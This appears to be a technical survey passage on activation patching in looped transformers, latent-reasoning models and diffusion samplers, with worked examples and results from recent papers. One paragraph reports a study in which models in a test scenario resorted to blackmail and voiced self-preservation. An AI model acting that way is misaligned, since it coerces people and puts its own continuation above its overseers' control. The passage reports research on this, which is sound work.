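$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i f_i(\tilde X) & \text{if token } i \text{ is among the top } k \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The block $f$ includes attention, which covers only the selected tokens $\tilde X$. Suppose $k = 2$ and four tokens have weights 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If a patch raises the third weight to 0.7, the third token replaces the second in the block, although nobody patched the second token. Later tokens can then no longer attend to the second token in that block. The total computation stays the same, so a researcher who logs only that total would miss the change.

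### Controlling the stopping time

Consider a loop that starts at $x = 0$. Each step moves $x$ halfway towards $c$, a number given in the input, and the loop stops once a step changes $x$ by 0.5 or less. The base run has $c = 8$, passes through 4, 6 and 7, and stops after step 4 at 7.5. The source run has $c = 24$ and reaches 18 after step 2. We copy this 18 into the base run after step 2 and let the loop continue towards 8.

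| How both runs stop | Steps, base and patched | Output, base and patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the halting rule | 4 and 7 | 7.50 and 8.31 | +0.81 |
| At the base run's stopping time | 4 and 4 | 7.50 and 10.50 | +3.00 |
| After a fixed budget of 10 steps | 10 and 10 | 7.99 and 8.04 | +0.05 |

Replaying the base run's stopping time measures a frozen-route effect, which is the effect of the copied state when the number of steps is held fixed. When the halting rule can instead stop the patched run at a different time, the run takes three extra steps, which undo most of the patch. To learn what an edit would do to a model in use, a researcher needs the result with the halting rule active, along with the change in the number of steps.

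A fixed budget turns off the halting rule in every run, so all inputs go through the same number of steps. This makes effects comparable across inputs, but measures them at a depth where the network might not have halted. A fixed budget also cannot always be used. *PonderNet* points out that adaptive computation time cannot sensibly continue past its stopping point, because the halting probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

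Either control can force the network to answer at a depth where it performs poorly even without a patch. Popescu and colleagues explain that this is partly due to the learned gate, because the probabilities $q_t$ also weight the training loss at each depth. If the gate rarely stops after loop 2, the network gets little training in answering at that depth.

They tested the consequences on modular arithmetic, using models that could run up to six loops. Models trained with fixed weights that favored early loops, and stopped by a simple confidence rule, reached 99% accuracy in about 1.5 loops on average. Models trained jointly with a gate, with the same weights as the gate's target, needed 2.8 to 3.6 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%. Fitting a new gate to the frozen states of a jointly trained model didn't help, so the problem lay in the states rather than the stopping rule. Researchers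 who force a stopping time should therefore report the unpatched accuracy at that depth alongside the effect of the patch.

### One pass or every pass

A patch attached to a reused layer acts on every pass unless the researcher specifies one. If we overwrite $x$ with 18 on every step from step 2 onward, $x$ stops changing, which meets the halting condition before the computation has finished. The run ends after step 3 with an output of 18, and the effect is 10.5, compared with 0.81 for the single patch. Holding a variable fixed can also keep a loop running forever, as an earlier section showed.

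We can also patch every pass with a different source value, using an alignment rule to choose the value for each pass. This is informative only if we patch part of the state, because copying the whole state on every pass replays the source run inside the base run.

Near a fixed point, a state that one more pass leaves unchanged, simple formulas describe both kinds of patch. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) approximates the loop near a fixed point $z^\star$ by

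$$z_{i+1} - z^\star \approx J(z_i - z^\star),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of one pass. If we add $\delta$ to the state once, the difference after $n$ more passes is about $J^n\delta$. If we add $\delta$ at the start and again after each pass, it is about

$$(I + J + \dots + J^n)\,\delta.$$

When every eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude below 1, the first expression shrinks to zero and the second approaches $(I - J)^{-1}\delta$. In our loop, $J$ is 0.5, so the effect of adding 1 to $x$ on one step fades to zero, while adding 1 on every step raises the final value by 2. Patching a single pass can therefore have no measurable effect even when patching every pass has a strong one.

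The effect can also change sign. With an eigenvalue of −0.8, a one-time perturbation of 1 becomes −0.8 after one step and +0.64 after two, so two researchers who stop one step apart would report effects of opposite sign. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* shows that applying only a fraction of each update can remove this oscillation without moving the fixed points.

### Stable loops in trained models

Many trained loops converge. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 math problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value on the 128th loop. Huginn, a retrofitted Llama and Parcae converged rapidly, while Ouro kept drifting. In a model that converges, each layer reaches its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every loop. Patching between late loops at the same layer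 therefore replaces the state with a nearly identical one, but patching between different layers does not.

The three models that converged read the input again on every loop, but Ouro doesn't. Blayney and colleagues found that, in randomly initialized networks, every design without this repeated input was unstable. Repeated input also lets the loop rebuild the base run's answer after a patch has overwritten it, so single patches should fade most in models that have it.

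A patch may not fade even if the loop converges, because the loop may have several fixed points and a large patch can push it towards a different one. A more direct test is to disturb the state and see whether the disturbance grows. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) did this for five model configurations. Only Huginn shrank disturbances, with a response ratio of 0.892. One of the other four, which applies its block eight times, had a ratio of 1.069.

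Tokens also converge at different times. In a 135-million-parameter looped model, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found that the median token had converged by loop 6, but about 10% of tokens were still changing at loop 8. Whitespace converged earliest and content words latest. Averaging the effect of patching at loop 8 across tokens would therefore mix tokens that can no longer change much with tokens that still can.

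If a patch on loop 3 of 32 has no effect on the output, the patched information may have been unimportant on that loop, or the later loops may have restored it. To tell which, a researcher can patch at several loops and plot the effect against the number of loops remaining, or read the output soon after the patch.

### What patches in looped models have found

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known negative result on looped reasoning, but does not use patching. Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's states into words over 16 loops while it solved short arithmetic problems. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should become readable before the final one. On 67 problems that Huginn solved, both became more likely together in the early loops, with the final result ahead. Lu and colleagues suggest patching as a next step. Both runs would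 need the same random starting state, because Huginn begins its loop from noise. Huginn's score on grade-school math without written reasoning rises from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then levels off, as we would expect if its states settle.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) patched small looped models trained to follow arrows around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in random order and gives a start node and a number of hops. The main model runs a four-layer block exactly eight times and has no halting rule. To patch a run, they copied in the state at the answer position from another run with the same arrows but a different start node, then let the remaining loops finish. They also had to patch the first digit of the answer, because otherwise the second digit usually stayed the same.

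On six-hop questions, two of the five trained copies of the model always gave the source run's answer when the patch came after loop 2, and a third always did when it came after loop 6. A fourth gave that answer 97% of the time when patched after loop 2. The fifth, which often failed without any patch, gave it 46% to 70% of the time. So the copied state determines which walk the model completes, and this effect lasts through to the output when at least two loops remain.

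A natural explanation is that the state holds the current node and each loop moves it along the arrows. The shared-arrow result alone can't show whether this is right, because a state that already encoded the rest of the source walk would produce the same answers. Sesodia and colleagues tested the explanation with source runs that had the same start node but different arrows. If it is right, the base run should continue from the copied node along its own arrows. Only one copy of the model did this more often than chance, and only in 19% of cases.

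Liang and colleagues found better evidence for step-by-step computation in two models that follow relations between entities. In one, they replaced the state at the readout position with the state from another example. The model then applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. This kind of combination mostly failed in the arrow task. The other model passes its intermediate results along the prompt. On 64 questions with 14 hops, more hops than it had seen in training, copying in the state at position 5 from a chain with a different start produced that chain's final answer 73.4% of the time.

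These states also record whether the model has already used a piece of information, so a patch's effect depends on which loop its state comes from. Just before the model used a relation, the researchers replaced the relation's state with its state from two loops later in the same run. In a test at hop 14, this reduced accuracy on that hop to 9.4%. Adding a single direction, estimated from earlier positions, restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect.

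In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) patched less of the state. Their model had to recall a chain of ten facts from its weights in six loops. At one token, they replaced only the component that a probe associated with the current entity. The later entities changed within one more loop, and so did the final answer. When the copied component came from a chain that reached the same entity through different relations, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases, so the patch probably did not work by carrying over some other feature of the source run.

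In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) decoded the states of a model with the same block size and width through its own output layer and never found the intermediate entities. But Massoli and colleagues could both read them with probes and change the answer by patching them. A value can therefore be in use without being readable through the output layer, which also weakens the negative evidence on Huginn.

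Lam-Muir found that the answer appears abruptly. On 340 questions, the correct answer first became the top prediction after a median of one loop for one-hop questions and four loops for ten-hop questions. The gap between the two leading answers typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits in that loop and by 0.2 or less in other loops. If a patch delays the answer by one loop and the researcher replays the old stopping time, the network may stop just before this jump. The patch would then seem to have destroyed the answer when it had only delayed it.

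After the answer appeared, the state vector kept growing in length, which hardly affected the output. A rule that waits for the raw state to stop changing could therefore keep a loop running long after its prediction has settled. A patch that changed only the state's length might change when the loop stops without changing the answer.

### The halting decision remains untested

No published study seems to have patched the halting decision. Lam-Muir used fixed numbers of loops, and planned but had not run an experiment that would force an answer just before or after the jump. Popescu and colleagues compared many stopping rules and forced exits at every depth, but did not copy activations between runs.

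Ouro would be a practical model for such an experiment because it has a learned gate and at most four loops. For each pair of inputs, a researcher could run the model with and without the patch and read the output after every loop from the patch onward. This would give every combination of state (patched or unpatched) and stopping time. Replacing only the gate's outputs with those from the source run would change the stopping time without changing the state.

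How much a patch could change the number of loops would depend on the questions. With thresholds chosen on validation data, the gate of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro stopped after an average of 2.72 loops on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, so a patch could shorten or lengthen many runs. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, it stopped after an average of 3.94, which leaves almost no room for longer runs. The average effect on accuracy may be small. In a timing test on another set of science questions, the gate reduced the average from 4 loops to 2.8, and accuracy fell only from 43% to 42%.

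### Generated text as a loop

A language model generating text also runs a variable number of times, once for each new token until it produces an end marker. If a patch changes one token, every later run takes the changed token as input, so the text may continue differently and end at a different point.

A researcher can force the model to process the answer it wrote without the patch, so that the patch can't have an effect by changing the text. The researcher can then measure how the patch changes each token's probability. This isolates the effect that passes through internal activations, but it can't show what the model would have written with the patch.

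When the generated text can change, the patch should usually be applied only once. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches a layer only while the model processes the prompt, then lets the model generate up to 4,096 tokens. The hook still runs for every new token but changes nothing, because otherwise it would write the stored prompt activations onto each generated token.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copy activations from each token of a written solution into a run that answers directly. To avoid problems with differing lengths, they always patch and measure at the position right after "The answer is". Patching single attention heads had no meaningful effect, but patching a set of heads together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning.

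Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, patched Qwen2.5-1.5B during text generation. The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times with random sampling, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions. Akarlar then copied the residual stream at one layer and one generation step between correct and false runs of the same prompt. Each patching rate below comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts.

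At the most effective layers, a false run's activation turned a correct run false in 87.5% of trials, while a correct run's activation repaired a false run in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a model easily falls into a false answer and has difficulty recovering from it. But when the model started again without a patch, it was correct only 10.4% of the time, so a patch that only made the model draw a fresh answer would also spoil most correct runs and repair few false ones. The controls all test repair. A more informative control would copy an activation from one correct run into another and count how often the answer becomes false.

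Akarlar also reports that patching four successive steps repaired 33.3% of false runs, compared with 12.5% for one step. However, the one-step patch at the same layer and step repaired 29.2% in another sweep and 33.3% in the table of controls, so the apparent benefit of a longer patch is no larger than the variation between the one-step results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a stable loop that erases single patches.

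### Hidden reasoning steps

Some models feed their hidden vectors back as input for several steps before they answer, without writing any text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a model with exactly six such steps, so each step in one run always matches the same step in another. The model received three numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and had to compute $s = x_1x_2 + 1$ and then $sx_3 + 1$, both modulo 50.

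They changed $x_2$ in the base run and copied in activations from the correct run. At the best layer, patching the marker just before the hidden steps restored all the answers. Patching the first hidden step restored about 80% and the second about 70%, but patching later steps restored none. Yet the intermediate result $s$ was readable at all six steps.

Patches at later steps may fail because the answer position can attend to every hidden step. A patch at step 1 changes the steps after it, whereas a patch at step 5 leaves the four earlier steps unchanged. In a separate test, Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one hidden step at a time, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. An early patch therefore spreads in this model, but it fades in a loop that settles to a fixed point. In both cases, whether a patch has an effect depends on when in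 the run it is applied.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, transplanted the whole sequence of hidden vectors from one problem to another. The transplant changed 2.5% of answers, and 48.3% of transplants moved the output towards the source problem's answer, about what we would expect if the direction were random. Removing all the hidden vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so the model did not depend on them much. These results give little support to the paper's description of the transplant as a transfer of reasoning plans.

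### One continuation or many

A single continuation after a patch is one of many texts the model could have written. Always choosing the most likely token makes the experiment repeatable, but a tiny patch can still flip a near-tie between two tokens and produce a very different text. Sampling many continuations shows how the patch changes the probability of each outcome. With 100 continuations per condition, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points for each rate and about 7 for the difference between the patched and unpatched rates. With Akarlar's three trials per prompt, the standard error of a rate for a single prompt can be as large as 29 points.

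In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning by sampling 100 continuations per sentence. In one experiment, they took sentences that a model wrote after seeing a hint at a wrong answer and added them, one at a time, after the same question without the hint. Across 40 questions, the share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. One continuation per sentence would have given a string of right and wrong answers in which this rise would be hard to see.

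The source of the inserted material also mattered. In a scenario where models could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage it. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in about a quarter of cases. This fell to 11% for sentences the model itself had produced at the insertion point, which also changed the final decision more. Activations copied from another run may have the same weakness as sentences from outside the run, since the model might not have reached that state from the base run's text.

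Removing a sentence often fails because the model writes the same idea again later, much as a stable loop restores a patched state. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them completely barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

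## Patching during diffusion sampling

Diffusion sampling also runs one network many times, but each run processes the whole image or stretch of text. Whether a patch can change which operations run depends mostly on the sampler, the rule that turns the network's predictions into the next state.

### From noise to an image

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, write a noisy image as $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $z_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions. Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step, the network looks at $z_t$ and the text prompt and produces an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. A simple sampler then works out the clean image that this estimate implies and adds back a smaller amount of the same noise:

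$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \alpha_{\text{next}}\, \hat z_0 + \sigma_{\text{next}}\, \hat\epsilon .$$

It repeats this until $\sigma$ reaches zero. Some samplers also add fresh random noise at each step.

Yamamoto and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for a preset 28 steps whatever the prompt, so step 6 of one run always corresponds to step 6 of another. The ordinary definition of an interchange intervention therefore applies to the unrolled run, unless the network itself contains routed layers.

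A sampler with adaptive step sizes estimates the error of each step, for example by comparing one full step with two half steps, and retries with a smaller step if the error is too large. A patch that makes the network's estimate change more sharply can therefore add steps. A patch can also trigger early stopping. Some samplers use a probe to predict the quality of the finished image and abandon runs with low predictions, so a patched run may never produce an image to measure.

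### Filling in masked text

At each step, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, a masked-diffusion language model predicts words for all the masked positions, and the sampler keeps a few of them. *TraceQuery* (2026) writes $\mathcal{A}_t$ for the set of positions filled at step $t$. The unmasking order is then the list

$$r = (\mathcal{A}_0, \mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_{T-1}),$$

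which is the route of the run.

Whether a patch can change this route depends on how the sampler chooses $\mathcal{A}_t$. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules. The first fills positions in random order, the second starts where the gap between the two most likely words is largest, and the third starts where the predicted distribution has the lowest entropy (the least uncertainty). If the random order is drawn in advance, no activation can influence it, so the free and frozen routes are identical. The other two rules rank positions against each other, so a patch at one position can delay when another is filled.

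A sampler that fills a fixed number of positions per step takes a fixed number of steps, but the order in which it fills the positions can vary. The number of steps can also vary if the sampler fills every position where the confidence of the model's prediction exceeds a threshold. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, every open-source diffusion language model uses the confidence of its predictions to guide sampling, so the order usually depends on activations.

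### A patch that changes only the order

Suppose a prompt asks for a city, its country and the language spoken there, and the model considers four answers possible:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris, France, French | 0.40 |
| Berlin, Germany, German | 0.30 |
| Vienna, Austria, German | 0.15 |
| Madrid, Spain, Spanish | 0.15 |

At each step, the sampler finds the masked position whose top word has the highest probability and writes that word there, breaking ties from left to right. When all three positions are masked, the top words are "Paris" (0.40), "France" (0.40) and "German" (0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45), so the sampler writes "German" first. "Berlin" and "Germany" then each have probability 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, so the sampler writes "Berlin" and then "Germany".

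We now patch the city position at the first step only, replacing its last-layer state with the one from a run on another prompt, where the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.60. Because the state is in the last layer, the patch affects only the prediction for the city at that step. The best guess at every position stays the same, but "Paris" now has the highest probability of these guesses. The sampler therefore writes "Paris" first, and the model then predicts "France" and "French" from it, so all three words change.

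With the order frozen, the sampler still writes "German" first and discards the patched prediction for the city. At the second step, the network makes a new prediction from text that contains "German". The answer is again Berlin, Germany, German, so the frozen-route effect is zero.

We can also run the model without the patch but in the patched run's order. The sampler then has to fill in the city first. It writes "Paris", with a probability of only 0.40, and "France" and "French" follow. The change in order is therefore enough to produce the whole effect.

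The result also depends on when we apply the patch:

| Patched step | Order free | Order frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris, France, French | Berlin, Germany, German |
| 2 | Berlin, Germany, German | Paris, ?, German |
| 3 | Berlin, Germany, German | Berlin, Germany, German |
| Every step | Paris, France, French | Paris, ?, German |

At step 2, the text contains "German", and Germany (0.67) scores higher than the patched Paris (0.60). With a free order, the sampler writes "Germany", and the patch is gone by step 3. With the order frozen, the sampler has to fill the city at step 2, so it writes "Paris" next to "German". The question mark stands for the country, which the model must then predict from a pair of words that is impossible according to the model. By step 3, the city is already filled, so the patch can't change it.

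### One step or every step

In standard masked diffusion, the network discards its activations after each step and recomputes all hidden states from the updated tokens (*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). A patch at one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing the tokens, including which positions stay masked. If the sampler makes the same choices as it would have without the patch, the patch has no effect on later steps, however much it changed the probabilities. Researchers can detect weaker effects by measuring the probabilities at the patched step.

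Applying the same edit at every step repeatedly overrides the network's response to the text generated so far, which is why "Paris" ended up next to "German".

In an image sampler, the state is continuous, so a small change can persist to the next step. But the last step sets $\sigma$ to zero and returns the final clean estimate, so an early edit affects the output only if it changes the network's later predictions.

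Suppose an image has a single pixel, which is either white (+1) or black (−1). We keep $\alpha$ at 1 and lower $\sigma$ from 4 to 2, 1 and 0. The network predicts white when $z$ is positive and black otherwise. Each of the first two steps moves $z$ halfway towards the predicted value. We start at $z = 2$ and force the prediction to black at different steps.

| Prediction forced to black | $z$ after each step | Final pixel |
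|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.5, 1.25, 1 | White |
| Step 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | White |
| Step 2 | 1.5, 0.25, 1 | White |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.5, −0.25, −1 | Black |
| Step 3 | 1.5, 1.25, −1 | Black |

Forcing the prediction at step 1 or step 2 alone has no lasting effect, but forcing both changes the pixel, so the effect of patching every step isn't the sum of the effects of patching each step alone. Patching only the last step does change the pixel, but only because no later step corrects the edit.

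### Random numbers as variables

So far, the sampler has always chosen the most likely word. It can also draw words at random, or start an image from random noise. These draws are variables of the causal model, and the patched run has to reuse their values from the base run, as with Ibeling's tape of coin flips.

Using the same random seed in both runs isn't always enough. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the sampler takes the next one for each draw. In the city example, the base run uses its first number for the language and its second for the city. After the patch, the sampler chooses the city first, using the number that the base run used for the language. It is safer to generate a separate number for each step and position in advance, whether or not the run uses it.

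There is also more than one way to turn random numbers into words. Suppose the base run gives Paris, Berlin and Vienna probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a patch changes them to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. One method draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose interval contains it. With $u = 0.65$, the base run produces "Berlin", whose interval is 0.4 to 0.7. After the patch, Berlin's interval is 0.1 to 0.6, so the same number gives "Vienna", even though the patch raised Berlin's probability by a larger factor than Vienna's. If we had listed Berlin first, its interval would have grown from 0–0.3 to 0–0.5, and no run that produced "Berlin" would have changed.

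The Gumbel-max construction does not depend on how we list the words. It draws a separate $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each word and chooses

$$\arg\max_i \big[\log p_i + G_i\big], \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i).$$

Each word $i$ is still chosen with probability $p_i$. To compare two runs, we keep the $G_i$ and change only the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019) proved in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that this rules out the odd result above. The choice can switch from word $i$ to word $j$ only if the intervention multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. A switch from Berlin to Vienna is therefore impossible, since the factor is 0.5/0.3 for Berlin and only 0.4/0.3 for Vienna.

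| How the two runs share randomness | Runs in which the word changes |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 69% |
| One shared number, Paris listed first | 40% |
| One shared number, Berlin listed first | 30% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 32% |

All four methods give the same average effect, with the patch making "Paris" 30 points less common, "Berlin" 20 points more common and "Vienna" 10 points more common. They give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run, and the trained network can't be used to choose between them because it supplies only the probabilities. The Gumbel-max construction has a reasonable property, but that doesn't make its counterfactuals correct.

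If the order is frozen, even the average effect depends on how the base and patched runs share random numbers. The patched run replays the base run's order, which depends partly on the words sampled in the base run. The relationship between the two runs' draws therefore affects which words and orders occur together. Papers that report frozen-order effects under random sampling should state how the runs share random numbers. Always choosing the most likely word avoids the problem, but the results then apply only to that way of sampling.

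### Experiments on image models

Causal work on text-to-image models predates most research on diffusion language models. In two 2024 papers, Basu and colleagues used causal methods to find where text-to-image models store knowledge of objects, styles and facts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) studied a 262-million-parameter network that generates small images of faces. Roy removed groups of layers and measured how much worse the network became at denoising. On synthetic faces, removing the middle layers raised the error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, an increase of about 154%, while removing the early encoder layers raised it by about 24%. The abstract gives a different range, 25.6% to 128.3%.

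These were ablations at one noise level, 300 on a scale of 1,000, not interchange interventions over a full sampling run. They show which layers matter for a single prediction, but not how much the finished image would change, because later steps may correct the error, as in the one-pixel example.

Yamamoto and colleagues patched complete runs. They generated pairs of images from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. To choose which components to patch, they trained a language model to answer questions about the image from the network's activations. They then ranked 1,375 attention and feedforward components by using attribution patching on the language model's answers at step 6. They replaced the highest-ranked components' outputs at every step with those from the other run. An AI judge decided whether the image now had the other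 run's attribute.

| Components replaced | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

The success rates are averages over five attributes. The large gap between ranked and random components is good evidence that a few components control these attributes. But because the swap covered all 28 steps, it can't show at which steps they do so.

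The trained language model gives some indirect evidence about timing. At step 6, it could already answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its answers about textures, clothing and colors improved much more by step 21. Early patches might therefore affect the layout most, and late patches the details. Testing this would require swapping the same components at a few steps at a time, since information can be present before the network uses it, and the language model may miss some of it.

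Patching an image model can also disrupt unrelated content in the picture. *ActErase* (2026) reports that replacing whole feature maps often does this, so its method patches only the entries most closely tied to the target concept.

### Patching and steering masked-diffusion models

Researchers have traced factual recall in masked-diffusion models much as Lu and colleagues did in mixture-of-experts models, by adding noise to the subject and restoring clean activations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that early feedforward layers matter most in LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), as they do in the autoregressive models it tested. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds that the effect of restoring states at the subject peaks in early layers of both models, while restoring states at the masked position matters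 only in the last few layers. Because this kind of tracing measures a prediction from one pass through the network, it avoids the problem of changes in unmasking order but reveals little about a full sampling run.

Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. During sampling, they added one such direction to the residual stream at each of 30 denoising steps. They edited every position in Dream but only the still-masked positions in LLaDA. They scored the result as the increase in the concept's presence plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency.

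At layer 23, the best score was 0.24 for Dream and 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable autoregressive model. At layer 27, the scores were 0.38 and −0.02, though Qwen did slightly better at layer 14 (0.14 against 0.11). Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models. Repetition may explain part of the advantage, because a diffusion model processes each position many times and receives the edit each time. Wang and colleagues matched the length of the text and the range of strengths, but did not test the edit at a single step. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measures what share of the growth in an attribute's features occurs in each block of steps, which suggests that timing matters.

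A patch can also change how far along the model acts as if it were. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found that the activations of LLaDA and Dream encode the fraction of positions already filled. They averaged the activations at each of 100 stages of progress and replaced the average for the current stage with the average for another:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{\text{current}} + \mu_{\text{target}} .$$

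In late layers, edits towards a later stage made the model more confident, and edits towards an earlier stage made it less so. Random changes of the same size had no such consistent effect. Later layers mostly corrected edits made at layer 6.

Rulli and colleagues did not measure the unmasking order. If confidence rose equally at every position, a sampler that fills the two most confident positions would still choose the same two, but one that fills every position above a confidence threshold would fill more. This is a problem for patches that copy a state from step 20 into step 5, because the state may raise confidence merely by coming from a later step. Researchers could use the same formula to remove the average difference between the steps before patching.

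### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind built from Gemma 4 26B, allows more kinds of change than a masked model. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe its sampler. The model starts with a block of random tokens instead of masks. Each step then works as follows:

1. The network predicts a distribution over words at every position.
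2. The sampler draws a candidate word for each position.
3. It keeps the candidates at positions with low entropy and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. It passes the tokens to the next step, along with a vector for each position that averages the word embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The sampler sorts the positions by entropy, $H_1 \le H_2 \le \dots$, and keeps the largest number $k$ for which

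$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_j - H_k \le 0.1 .$$

If four positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30, the sampler keeps three, because the two lowest sum to 0.07, which is below the limit of 0.1. If a patch raises the lowest entropy from 0.02 to 0.06, the two lowest sum to 0.11. The sampler then keeps only two positions, and the one with entropy 0.08 gets a random token although nobody patched it.

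The sampler makes this selection again at every step, so it can replace words it kept earlier. It stops when entropy is low and the predictions no longer change, usually after 12 to 16 steps out of at most 48. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, so a single patch could change which experts run, as well as which words the sampler keeps and how many steps it takes, and freezing only one of these would still let the others change.

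A patch can also affect later steps without changing any token, because the vectors passed between steps carry the full set of predicted probabilities. Engels and colleagues tested how much of this set the model needs. At every step and position, they kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens, or of tokens above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed at their usual level.

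This makes the state between steps a promising place to patch, since it is largely readable and everything one step passes to the next goes through it. Engels and colleagues estimate that the longest chain of computation without a readable stage is 28.6 times as long as in ordinary Gemma if the state is treated as unreadable, but 1.1 times as long if it is treated as readable.

They also tracked the model's predictions in individual examples. When they asked for the number of squares between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning, the model first predicted 9 and changed it to 8 after filling in the reasoning. (Nine is correct if 400 counts.) In another example, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first and replaced it only after working out later terms.

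Engels and colleagues describe the temporary 3 as causally necessary for the later terms, but they only observed the order of events. The model might compute those terms from other activations and write the 3 as a by-product. A researcher could use patching to test this, by changing the 3 to a 4 partway through sampling and checking whether the later terms change to match. They would have to edit both the token and the vector at that position, because the vector would otherwise still encode the 3. Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps among their open problems.

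### Copying half-written text between runs

Liao and Li (2026) appear to have published the closest experiment, in *The Answer Is Not the State*, but they copied tokens instead of activations. They gave 150 multiple-choice questions to Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA (an improved version of LLaDA). At step 2 of 32, each run received evidence for either the correct answer or a particular wrong one. At step 24, they replaced the reasoning written so far with the reasoning from the run that had received the opposite evidence, masked the answer again, and let the model finish. The question, the evidence in the base run and the random seed stayed the same.

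The copied reasoning lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0% with correct evidence and raised it from 29.1% to 48.2% with misleading evidence. On average, the patch shifted accuracy by 17.8 points in the direction favoured by the source run's answer.

Copying the reasoning also copies which positions are filled and which are still masked, and this pattern could account for part of the effect. As a control, Liao and Li shuffled the copied words among the same filled positions. The intact text moved accuracy 28.3 points further towards the source's answer than the shuffled text did, so its influence depends on word order. But shuffling also makes the text less fluent, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of its meaning.

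These figures also imply that the models followed the evidence about 10 points more when their reasoning was shuffled than when it was intact. The existing text seems to have interfered with their use of the evidence. In another test that supports this, the researchers supplied correct evidence at step 20 and, at step 24, masked either the answer alone or the answer and all the reasoning. Accuracy was 55.6% when they masked only the answer and 96.7% when they masked both. Masking both without useful evidence gave only 33.6%, so a second attempt alone does not explain the improvement.

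The size of this effect depends on the model and the task. On 100 questions with short written answers, masking the reasoning as well raised LLaDA's accuracy by 46 percentage points more when evidence was present than when it was absent. This difference was 63 points for iLLaDA and only 1 point for Dream.

The effect of correct evidence on arithmetic problems in Dream depended on when it was added. Adding it at step 2, when 78% of answers were still masked, improved accuracy by 36 points. Adding it at step 20, when only 16% were masked, gave no improvement. In LLaDA, 78% of answers were already filled by step 2, and correct evidence did not help at any of the times tested. The sampler never revises a filled position, so a late change cannot alter a finished answer.

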